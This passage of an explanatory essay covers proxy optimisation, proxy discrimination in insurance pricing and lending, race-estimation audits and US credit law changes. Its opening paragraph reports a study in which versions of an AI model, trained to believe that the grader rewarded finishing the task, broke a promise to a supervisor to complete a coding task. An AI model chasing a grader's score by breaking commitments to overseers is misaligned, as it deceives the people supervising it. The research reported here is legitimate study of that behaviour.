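A model can adapt to a proxy as well. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the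 task, and another on documents stating that it rewarded honesty. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late version, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. Ordinary tests cannot reveal this tendency when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, because a model that pursues the score then behaves the same as one that pursues the goal.

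### When optimising a proxy stays harmless

If everyone can game a rule equally well, their scores all shift by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, although people waste effort. Gaming can even improve predictions if it is easiest for the people a lender wants. Björkegren and colleagues point out that some changes in behaviour serve the goal directly, as when students prepare for an exam by learning the subject. A lender that rewards applicants for paying off other debts may likewise get safer borrowers.

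A high minimum for the attributes a proxy omits can prevent the harm. If a law guaranteed borrowers at least 3 of the 10 units in the loan example, a system that started at a = 1 and maximised a would stop at a = 7. U would rise from 2.2 to 3.0, a little below its best possible value.

When a proxy equals the goal plus an error, the outcome depends largely on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi represent stronger optimisation by accepting only cases above an increasingly high cutoff on the proxy. In one example, which they call "benign", the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which extreme values are very rare, and the goal varies more than the error. If the goal's variance is twice the error's and the two are independent, raising a high cutoff by 3 raises the average goal by about 2. The correlation between proxy and goal within the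 selected group still shrinks towards zero as the cutoff rises, so a developer looking only at that group might wrongly conclude that the proxy had stopped working.

Errors that are occasionally enormous are more dangerous. Suppose 20 out of 100,000 loan applicants earn more than $500,000 a year, and typing mistakes add a zero to the incomes of 100 people who earn $60,000. Stated income is accurate for 99.9% of applicants, but only one in six of those who appear to earn more than $500,000 really does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves more generally that if the error follows a power law, a distribution in which huge values are fairly common, and has a thicker tail than the goal, then among the highest values of the proxy, a higher proxy tends to go with a lower goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example where the error and the goal are related and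 the average goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy cutoff rises.

These results apply to very strict selection. The 100 typing errors would barely affect a lender that approves 70% of applicants, but a lender that offered a special loan to those with the highest stated incomes would give most of the money to the wrong people. Developers rarely know how large the errors can get, because they cannot observe the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal, so that a huge error in one has less effect on the total. In the typing example, a lender could compare each stated income with the applicant's tax return before making an offer.

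## Inputs that stand in for a protected trait in insurance pricing

Insurers set prices by predicting claims, but the law forbids them to use some traits that predict claims well. For example, an insurer in the European Union may not charge men and women different premiums, even if one sex costs more to insure. Insurers can easily delete the trait from their data, but a model fitted to the remaining inputs will often recover much of the same information.

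### How a model recovers a trait it never sees

Suppose an insurer has two groups of customers of equal size, with expected claims of 100 a year per person in the low-cost group and 200 in the high-cost group. The law forbids the insurer to use group membership in pricing but allows it to use postcode. Members of the same group have the same expected claims wherever they live, but the low-cost group makes up 80% of customers in postcode A and 20% in postcode B.

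A model that sees only postcodes will predict the average cost in each:

A: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120

B: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180

The insurer now charges 60 more in B, although living there does not raise anyone's claims. Comparing premiums with claims would show no error, because the predictions are right on average in both places.

Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. When a model lacks a variable that matters, the inputs correlated with it absorb its effect:

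apparent effect of postcode = its own effect + effect of group × difference in group shares

Here the effect of postcode is 0 + 100 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 60. It would fall to zero if the insurer added group membership to the model. An auditor who knows the trait can therefore fit the model with and without it and see how much an input's weight changes. Tschantz traces this approach back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, but warns that it can mislead when inputs overlap. If two inputs are always equal, some methods give each a weight of 0.5 when both are available and a weight of 1 when only one is, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

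According to *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024), a protected trait inferred from other inputs affects prices only if the inputs carry information about the trait and the trait makes a difference to expected claims among people with the same inputs. The second condition fails if, for example, a device in the car records driving so well that the driver's sex adds nothing to the prediction. Better data on the real causes of claims can therefore reduce the problem.

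Deleting suspicious inputs is less reliable. It would work in the example, where the model has only one input, but a real model may have hundreds. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model will rely on less obvious proxies if the obvious ones are removed. They consider this "virtually inevitable" when a forbidden trait helps to predict the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly.

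### The discrimination-free price

An insurer can instead keep the inputs and change how it averages over the trait. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, start from μ(x, d), the expected cost of a customer with permitted inputs x and protected trait d. A price that ignores the trait is

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

where the sum runs over the values of the trait, and P(d | x) is the share of customers with inputs x who have trait d. This share is how postcode gets its false effect, since it is different in A and B. The discrimination-free price replaces it with a fixed weight:

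h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

The weights P*(d) must be the same for everyone. The simplest choice is each group's share of all customers. In the example, the two groups are the same size, so the price is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 in both postcodes.

| Customer | Share of customers | Expected cost | Price that ignores the trait | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost group, postcode A | 40% | 100 | 120 | 150 |
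| High-cost group, postcode A | 10% | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Low-cost group, postcode B | 10% | 100 | 180 | 150 |
| High-cost group, postcode B | 40% | 200 | 180 | 150 |

Postcode drops out of the price here only because it has no effect of its own. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health insurance example in which smoking does have its own effect. Women make more claims than men, and are 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. A model that ignores sex predicts 0.229 claims per unit of cover for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. The discrimination-free figures are 0.200 and 0.184. Smokers still pay more, but the gap is about 70% smaller because it no longer includes the part that came from the large share of women among smokers.

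The main practical obstacle is that the insurer needs past records that include the protected trait to estimate μ(x, d). Insurers often lack this information, and customers may not want to share it. The insurer doesn't need a new customer's sex or race to quote a price, since h*(x) depends only on the permitted inputs.

A representative sample may be enough. Lindholm and colleagues show in *What is fair?* that an insurer can fit the price directly by weighting each record by the trait's overall share divided by its share among people with the same inputs. In postcode A, each low-cost record gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each high-cost record 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For every 100 customers there, the 80 low-cost customers then count as 50 and the 20 high-cost customers also count as 50, so the weighted average is 150. If the insurer estimates those shares badly, the weights introduce a new bias.

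Some combinations of inputs and protected trait do not exist. If one input is a degree from a girls' college, the insurer can have no data on what a man with that degree would cost to insure. It has to drop the input or assume that the cost difference between men and women is the same with that degree as it is among other customers.

Customers in postcode A cost an average of 120 to insure but pay 150, while customers in B cost 180 and pay the same 150. If a rival ignores the trait and charges 120 in A, the first insurer will lose its customers there and lose an average of 30 on each one it keeps in B. Insurers call this *adverse selection*. A rule that binds every insurer would prevent this undercutting, though some people in A might still buy less insurance.

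Total premiums may not match total claims, either. In the smoking example, the discrimination-free prices bring in 110.77 against claims of 112. The insurer can close this gap by raising the fixed weight on women from 44.8%, their share of the portfolio, to 48.3%.

Finally, the discrimination-free price predicts claims less accurately. *What is fair?* includes a simulation in which claims depend on age and sex. The average squared error is 100 for a model that uses both, 197 for one that ignores sex, and 218 for the discrimination-free price. Most of the lost accuracy comes from dropping sex as an input, and about a sixth comes from preventing age from standing in for it.

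### Competing definitions of proxy discrimination

Researchers' definitions of proxy discrimination disagree even about the postcode surcharge, which looks like a clear case. Tschantz considers whether an input is associated with the trait, whether it affects the prediction, whether outcomes differ between groups, and whether one of these facts explains another. He concludes that the term covers several related concerns and has no single clear definition.

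The definition of a proxy as any input associated with a protected trait is too broad. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is correlated with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it in place of race.

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link to that group. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly increase the risk of some cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. It would probably stop predicting claims if the model included genetic risk.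 Membership is not a proxy for race, even if most of those who pay more are black, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race. The definition does not require intent, so it can apply even if the insurer does not know why membership predicts claims.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) looks instead at what the model computes. Under its strict definition, a model uses a proxy if the result of some step in its calculation affects the output, and that result and the trait can each be worked out exactly from the other. Examining the steps matters when an input has many values. A full postcode might reveal someone's race, but it is not a proxy under this definition because race does not reveal the postcode. If the model sorts postcodes into two bands that coincide with race, however, the band is a proxy.

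These definitions give opposite answers in two cases.

| Case | Prince and Schwarcz | Datta and colleagues, strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Postcodes that are 80% and 20% low-cost, used to price insurance | Proxy discrimination: postcode predicts claims only because of its link to the group | No proxy use: postcode does not reveal the group exactly |
| Men's and women's locker rooms, used to predict which exit a gym visitor wants | No proxy discrimination: the room is useful because of where it is | Proxy use: the room reveals sex exactly, and sex reveals the room |

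Tschantz uses the locker room to show how odd the second answer is, since sex has little to do with which exit someone wants. Datta and colleagues also offer a looser definition, which measures the association on a scale from 0 to 1. The postcodes score only about 0.16, so whether they count as a proxy depends on the threshold an auditor picks. Even when an input counts as a proxy, Datta and colleagues leave a person to judge whether its use is inappropriate, because the law may excuse it.

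For insurance, asking why an input is useful seems the better test. It identifies the surcharge of 60 as the problem, which a strict test of association would miss because the postcodes are mixed. It also allows for degrees, as with smoking, where part of the higher price reflects smoking and part reflects sex. However, the auditor needs data on the trait to apply it.

### Actuarial fairness and equal treatment

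Insurers have their own principle of fairness, *actuarial fairness*, under which each customer's premium should match their expected claims. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, describe it as central to well-functioning insurance markets. In the postcode example, it requires prices of 100 and 200, which the law forbids. The price that ignores the trait still matches average cost within each postcode, while the discrimination-free price matches it only across all customers together.

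Supporters of actuarial fairness argue that nobody has to pay for someone else's higher risk and that low-cost customers have no reason to leave. Critics argue that customers did not choose their sex or race, and that a group average can be a poor guide to any one member. Under a ban on using the trait, some customers subsidize others so that all are treated equally.

Equal treatment can mean that the trait plays no part in setting anyone's price, or that the groups pay the same on average, which researchers call *demographic parity*. The discrimination-free price achieves both in the postcode example, but only by coincidence. *What is fair?* gives a case in which expected claims depend only on age and the men in the portfolio are on average ten years older than the women. The men pay more on average, even though age is not standing in for sex.

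The reverse can also happen. Suppose that the roads in postcode B are quieter, which cuts everyone's expected claims there by 60. The low-cost group now costs 40 in B and the high-cost group costs 140. A model that ignores the trait predicts

B: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 140 = 120

This is the same as the price in A, so both groups pay 120 and demographic parity holds. But people in B get no discount for their quieter roads, because the model cancels it with a surcharge for the group that most of them belong to. The discrimination-free price is 150 in A and 90 in B. The high-cost group then pays 102 on average and the low-cost group pays 138, so removing the proxy effect has opened a gap that favours the group that costs more to insure. A regulator who wants both demographic parity and prices free of proxy discrimination has to decide which matters more.

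Researchers who have worked on this problem for years have also classified such a flat price in two ways. Under the definition in *What is fair?*, prices involve proxy discrimination if they would change when the inputs were no longer linked to the trait and all else stayed the same. The flat price of 120 would change, so it involves proxy discrimination. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, argue that a price that is the same for everyone cannot discriminate by proxy, because it does not distinguish between customers.

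Their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in prices that remains after the auditor finds the closest match among prices built with fixed weights. The flat price scores 0. The original prices of 120 and 180 score 1, because the two postcodes would have the same price without the proxy effect. A companion measure, the share of the variation that lies between the groups' average prices, is only 0.36 for the same prices. An audit that reported only this second figure would make the problem look much smaller.

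### The European ban on sex-based premiums

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but it let member states make an exception where statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court held that an exception with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment.

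Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) write in *Insurance Pricing* that insurers may not price by sex, either directly or indirectly. European Commission guidelines issued after the ruling still allow inputs that are correlated with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right. In the smoking example, this would allow the part of the surcharge that reflects smoking, but an insurer needs data on sex to separate that part from the rest.

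Occupation can stand in for sex because many jobs are done mostly by men or mostly by women. Where women cost a car insurer less than men, refitting the pricing model without sex should lower premiums for jobs done mostly by women and raise them for jobs done mostly by men, because of omitted-variable bias. Comparing quotes from before and after the ban could reveal this shift, but not whether insurers made it on purpose or just refitted their models.

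### How large the effect is in two portfolios

Abootalebi and colleagues developed a way to measure proxy effects in an existing pricing model. They change one of a customer's inputs and split the resulting price change into two parts. The direct effect is the change in expected cost for people with a given trait. The proxy effect comes from the change in the probability that the customer has the trait. With two groups whose costs differ by a fixed amount, it is

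proxy effect = change in probability × difference in cost between the groups

In the original example, moving from postcode A to postcode B raises the probability of being in the high-cost group by 0.6. The proxy effect is 0.6 × 100 = 60, and the direct effect is zero.

The method's first test used a public dataset of motor policies. Women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of men with the same other characteristics, so inferring sex would help a model predict claims. But age, the input under study, was only weakly related to sex, and the price that ignored sex was very close to the discrimination-free price for individual policies. In an artificial version of the data where the link between age and sex was about ten times stronger, the proxy effects were also about ten times larger, though the direct effect of age was still larger overall.

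The second dataset held about 172,600 European insurance records with eleven permitted inputs. Women's expected claim frequency was 7.7% higher than that of men with the same inputs, and a model could predict sex from the inputs with an AUC of 0.62. Changing one input at a time for 1,000 policyholders produced a median direct effect of 9.6% of the average premium and a median proxy effect of 0.24%. Only one proxy effect in twenty exceeded 1.11%.

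One influential category in this dataset was associated with fewer claims but was more common among women. People in this category received a discount, which its proxy effect made slightly smaller. Because women received the discount more often than men, the reduction narrowed the gap between what women and men paid.

These small effects are reassuring about proxies for sex in these two datasets, but the results do not generalize far. The researchers fitted deliberately simple models of their own and did not test the prices insurers had charged. The permitted inputs were also poor predictors of sex, whereas an address in a segregated city is a much better predictor of race.

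### Colorado's draft test and the Illinois quotes

Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers that use algorithms or outside consumer data. In 2023, its insurance regulator adopted a rule on how life insurers must oversee these algorithms and data, and published a draft rule that would make them test their underwriting for unequal results. It extended the oversight rule to car and health insurers in 2025.

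Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, identify two tests in Colorado's draft. One checks whether prices still differ between racial groups after the insurer accounts for legitimate risk factors, with a tolerance of 5%. The other looks for proxies by checking whether an input's weight changes when race is added to the model. They write that Colorado now requires firms to show that their pricing does not discriminate, but the only Colorado document they cite is the draft, which is not binding by itself.

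Huang and Hooker applied both tests to car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 companies in Illinois. The quotes were all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, in 923 zip codes. The dataset did not include race, so the researchers used a group proxy, whether at least half of a zip code's residents were not white.

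The average premium was $482 in these minority zip codes and $356 in the others, a difference of about 35%. The state's figures for the cost of claims differed by only about 12%. After adjusting for those figures and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker found that all 34 companies charged more in minority zip codes, by between $34 and $158 a year. Every company failed the test because each of these differences was more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51.

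For the proxy test, Huang and Hooker checked whether the weight on the state's risk figure changed when they added the minority indicator. The usual formula for the margin of error treats the two regressions as if they used separate samples, although both use the same quotes. With that formula, no company's change was statistically significant. The corrected margin of error was 92% smaller on average, and all 34 changes were significant. They flagged the 16 companies where the weight changed by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves.

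The proxy result adds less to the first result than it seems to. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, the change in the risk figure's weight equals the price gap for minority zip codes multiplied by a measure of how closely those zip codes are linked to the risk figure. Every company had such a gap, so any link would change the weight for every company. The risk figure also pools all insurers' claims in each zip code from 2012 to 2014, so it does not reflect any one company's experience. The researchers tested it because the public data contained no other rating variable. A change in its weight does not show that any insurer's own model was inferring race.

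The price gaps are harder to dismiss, but they have several possible explanations. The insurance industry objected to ProPublica's original analysis because the state's figure imperfectly measures each company's risk, and an insurer's own customers in minority zip codes may cost it more than that figure. A quote can also include a margin based on what customers are willing to pay, regardless of claims. Regulators could separate these explanations by comparing each company's premiums with its own claims in the same zip codes.

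## Proxies in lending and the law that governs them

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations of unfair lending. One allegation concerned an input proxy. Earnest had scored some applicants partly on how often other people from their college defaulted on loans.

### The college default rate

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a figure that the US Department of Education produces for each college. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which sets out the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, describes the model as a scorecard. Earnest's staff chose inputs and weights that they thought would predict default, and applicants with higher scores got better interest rates.

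The college's rate stood in for the applicant's own chance of defaulting. It could well carry some information about that chance, for example if graduates of some colleges find better-paid jobs. But it also depends on who enrols. As with the postcodes in the insurance example, a college can have a high default rate just because fewer of its students have families who could cover a missed payment, even if attending it raises nobody's risk. If black students are more likely to attend such colleges, they will more often be penalized for their classmates' finances.

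The state alleged that the input made black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. It argued that each use violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against credit discrimination, and therefore also the state's consumer protection law. The settlement document contains no figures for the gap and no information on whether the college default rate helped to predict defaults. The state also alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its inputs were predictive and never tested its models for disparate impact.

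Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing by settling, so no court has ruled on them.

If the state is right, the input may have affected loan decisions even after Earnest dropped it. The state alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, which it launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. A model built to replicate earlier decisions can learn to copy whatever shaped them, including an input it no longer uses. Until 2018, the refinancing decisions also included overrides by staff, who could, for instance, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.

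Applicants might not have discovered any of this. Federal law entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them. Earnest's employees picked those reasons from a drop-down menu. According to the state, some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that the models used, so employees chose another reason.

Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the college default rate or a college's rank in any model. It also may not automatically reject non-citizens who lack a green card, as the state said it did until June 2023. The company must test its models for unfair lending every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep each applicant's inputs, prediction, decision and price, and the repayment history of any loan. Keeping these records matters more than banning the two inputs, because other inputs could carry much of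 the same information.

In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office presents the case as a warning to other lenders. It also cites its April 2024 advice that existing state laws on discrimination and consumer protection apply to AI.

### Fewer inputs or better data

The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that banning inputs to a lending model often fails to remove disparities. She used mortgage data to simulate a lender that sets prices with machine learning. Excluding race and its proxies did not reliably remove the racial gaps in prices, because so many of the remaining inputs were correlated with race. In some cases, a model that used race produced smaller gaps than one that did not. She concludes that regulators should examine the prices a model produces instead of its list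 of inputs.

A separate problem is that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, as Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021). Even a score that is calibrated for such a group can harm it. Suppose half of a group has a 5% risk of default and the other half a 25% risk. The lender from the earlier examples, with its 14% cutoff, would approve the first half and earn an average of 65 on each loan. If the group's credit files are too thin to tell the two halves apart, everyone gets a score of 15%, which is correct on average but leads the lender to refuse them all.

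Blattner and Nelson trace most of the imprecision to thin credit files and little of it to the ban on using protected traits. In their model of the US mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups would roughly halve the gaps in approval rates. Deleting inputs would not make scores equally precise, and could make them less precise for people with thin files by leaving the lender with less information about them.

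### An audit that compares profits

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 by an online lending platform that shared its records. Software made every approval and pricing decision without using race or sex. The researchers had all the inputs to the platform's risk model, which outside auditors almost never get.

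Their test goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and loses everything when a borrower defaults. It must then charge an interest rate r that satisfies

(1 − p) × (1 + r) = 1.08

where p is the probability of default. A borrower with a 10% risk pays 20%. If people whom the lender scores at 10% in fact default 12% of the time, it earns only 5.6% on them, so they are getting cheap credit for their risk. If they default 8% of the time, it earns 10.4%, and they are overpaying.

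Differences in profit between groups are a better sign of mispricing than differences in default rates, because the interest rate should make up for differences in risk. A lender could apply the same 14% cutoff to everyone and approve one group whose members all have a 5% risk of default and another whose members all have a 12% risk. The second group would default more than twice as often, even though the lender had judged everyone's risk correctly.

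The platform earned an annual return of 7.7% on loans to black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Relative to their risk, black borrowers therefore got better prices than the other three groups, and men got better prices than women.

Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations. One was that a cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but this lender had set higher-than-average target returns for black borrowers and for men. The other was that those groups might have been better at shopping around and turning down bad offers, but the same gaps appeared when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

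The most likely cause is a miscalibrated risk score. The lender would not share its score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. It underestimated how often black borrowers default and slightly overestimated how often women do. The lender's own score appears to have had the same fault, because among borrowers paying the same interest rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

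Adding race and sex to the model corrected its calibration but barely changed its overall ability to rank borrowers (the AUC went from 0.665 to 0.667). A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to add them. The table shows how the researchers expect decisions to change.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 percentage points | +0.8 points |
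| Other racial groups | about +1 | little change |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 | little change |

A lender can't legally make this correction, because using race or sex to set someone's price is disparate treatment. It could instead look for new inputs that explain the difference, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in a bad month. But Coots and colleagues doubt that lenders could easily collect such data.

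The correction is also not obviously fairer. It would give people with the same risk the same price, which women in this dataset did not get. But it would also make credit harder to get and more expensive for black applicants, whose higher default rates may result from past discrimination in jobs and housing. Measures of calibration can't settle whether loan prices should reflect those rates, because that is a dispute about the goal.

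The audit covers only one lender's prices. A lender that rejected black applicants at random and treated the rest correctly would pass a profit test. Still, the researchers cite other studies with similar findings, including one in which consumer credit scores underestimated risk for black borrowers and another in which the scores overestimated risk for women with poor credit.

### Language models as underwriters

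Lenders have also begun to consider language models, which can read a whole application and recommend a decision without training on past loans. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave several models real mortgage applications after varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. With the main model, black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved as often as white applicants. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates.

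Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment also gave the models the applicant's race, which a lender would leave out. It is harder to tell whether a model infers race from a name, a college or an address. A developer who fits a scorecard can at least list its inputs, but a language model may respond to anything in the text.

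### How auditors estimate race

Coots and colleagues did not know the races of the borrowers they studied. Mortgage lenders must collect this information, but the law generally bars other lenders from asking for it. Auditors therefore rely on a proxy for race, most often Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

BISG starts with a surname. Census tables show what share of people with that name belong to each racial group. The method then adjusts those shares for where the person lives. For surname s and area g, the probability that someone belongs to group r is

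P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

where P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are black and 40% are white. One neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. Someone there with that surname has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.6) = 27% chance of being black. If the neighbourhood's figures were the other way round, the chance would be 86%.

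A newer version adds first names. Both versions assume that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This is often false, for example because relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other.

Regulators have based large cases on these estimates. In 2013, the CFPB (the federal consumer finance regulator) and the Department of Justice ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million over discriminatory loan pricing. Republican staff on a congressional committee later called the CFPB's methods "junk science".

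Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured how far estimates of race can mislead. They used the records of about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their own race when they register. They estimated each voter's race from name and zip code, then assigned the most probable group. Of the voters labelled black, 74% were black and 22% were white. The method also labelled nearly a third of all black voters as white.

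Errors like these should make gaps look smaller. If some white people are labelled black and vice versa, the average prices for the two labels move closer together. If 20% of the people under each label belong to the other group, a true gap of $10 appears as $6.

Xin and colleagues then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. The table compares the premium gaps with white voters, in dollars a month. The middle column shows the gaps that mislabelling alone would produce if the labels were otherwise unrelated to price.

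| Group | Gap using stated race | Gap expected from mislabelling alone | Gap using estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The audit based on estimated race overstated the gap for black voters by 29%. It still overstated the gap after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, giving $2.27 instead of $1.74.

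This happens because the errors depend on where people live. The method tends to label a white person in a mostly black area as black and a black person in a mostly white area as white. The estimate therefore partly measures the address, which also sets the premium. If premiums are higher in mostly black areas, the labels track neighbourhood prices more closely than people's actual race does.

This dataset probably exaggerates the effect, since a voter's premium could vary only with zip code, age and sex, whereas a loan price also depends on the borrower's own finances. The error's direction is uncertain in lending too. Xin and colleagues cite some mortgage studies in which using estimated race made gaps look larger and others in which it made them look smaller, so an auditor can't treat the measured gap as a minimum.

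The same uncertainty affects the profit audit. Coots and colleagues suggest that the true racial gap may be larger than the one they report, but it could also be smaller. Their "race-aware" model used BISG probabilities, which are based on surname and address, so some of the improvement in calibration might come from neighbourhood rather than race. Their results for women don't have this weakness, because they estimated sex from first names alone.

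Xin and colleagues conclude that such an audit can show where to look for discrimination but cannot prove it. A more reliable option would be for a trusted third party to hold people's self-reported race and run the comparison without showing that data to the lender.

### What the 2026 rule changed

Until recently, these audits mattered legally largely because of disparate impact, which Regulation B, the federal rules on credit discrimination, had recognised since 1977. The CFPB's April 2026 rule removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July. The remaining ban on deliberate proxies covers neutral criteria "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait.

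The CFPB bases this mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. Other civil rights laws include wording about effects. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on those words in 2015 when it held that the Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB found no comparable wording in the credit law. The regulators who wrote the 1977 rule had relied instead on congressional reports, including a Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB considers those reports too weak to outweigh the text.

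The CFPB also argues that disparate impact liability encourages the conduct the law forbids. A lender that fears a claim may study how its policies affect each racial group and adjust them until the disparities shrink, which could mean treating people differently by race. The CFPB thinks this raises constitutional problems. It also thinks the fear of claims discourages lenders from trying new methods, including AI models that might extend credit to more people.

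Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The best argument against the CFPB's reading comes from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on home loans and similar transactions forbids discrimination in words much like the credit law's and doesn't mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in the same 2015 case that this section covers disparate impact too. The CFPB answers that the section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if it covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no such exemption. That is a real difference, but the CFPB acknowledges that the Court explained this part of its decision only briefly.

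Earlier rulings also slightly favour the critics. Two federal appeals courts had found that the credit law covers disparate impact, and two more had assumed this without deciding it. The CFPB replies that neither of the first two courts analysed the law's text, and a higher court later set aside one of those decisions for other reasons. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The CFPB accepts that courts have the final say, so its rule may not settle the matter.

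Commenters also warned that intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. Suppose a lender's software tries a thousand inputs and keeps the hundred that best predict default, including the college default rate. No person chose that input, let alone chose it to harm black applicants. The CFPB responded that the law still bans proxies used as a pretext, and that if neutral policies with unequal results are now legal, Congress made that choice. It left the courts to decide whether statistics alone could prove intent.

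The table applies the old and new versions of Regulation B to four practices.

| Practice | Before 21 July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Adding race to a model to correct its calibration | Barred as disparate treatment | Barred as disparate treatment |
| Using zip code in order to keep out black applicants | Barred | Barred |
| Using the college default rate because it predicts default, with worse results for black applicants | Allowed if it met a business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well | Allowed |
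| Using the college default rate without checking that it predicts default, with the same results | Open to challenge | Allowed unless someone proves an intention to discriminate |

The last row is close to what Massachusetts alleged against Earnest. The state did not claim that Earnest chose the input to disadvantage anyone, so the federal part of its case would probably fail under the new rule.

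The change also affects the mispricing that Coots and colleagues found. Before July, women who paid too much for their risk might have had a disparate impact claim under Regulation B, although the lender could not have used sex to correct the prices. The rule still forbids that correction, but the unequal prices no longer violate it. Lenders also face less federal pressure to search for another model with smaller gaps.

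The CFPB's older rule let lenders run special credit programmes for groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow, and in some cases require participants to share a trait such as race. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer require a shared race, colour, national origin or sex. In May 2026, the agency also dropped loan prices and reasons for refusal from the data it requires on small business lending, which will make it harder for outsiders to test those loans.

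### Who can still bring a case

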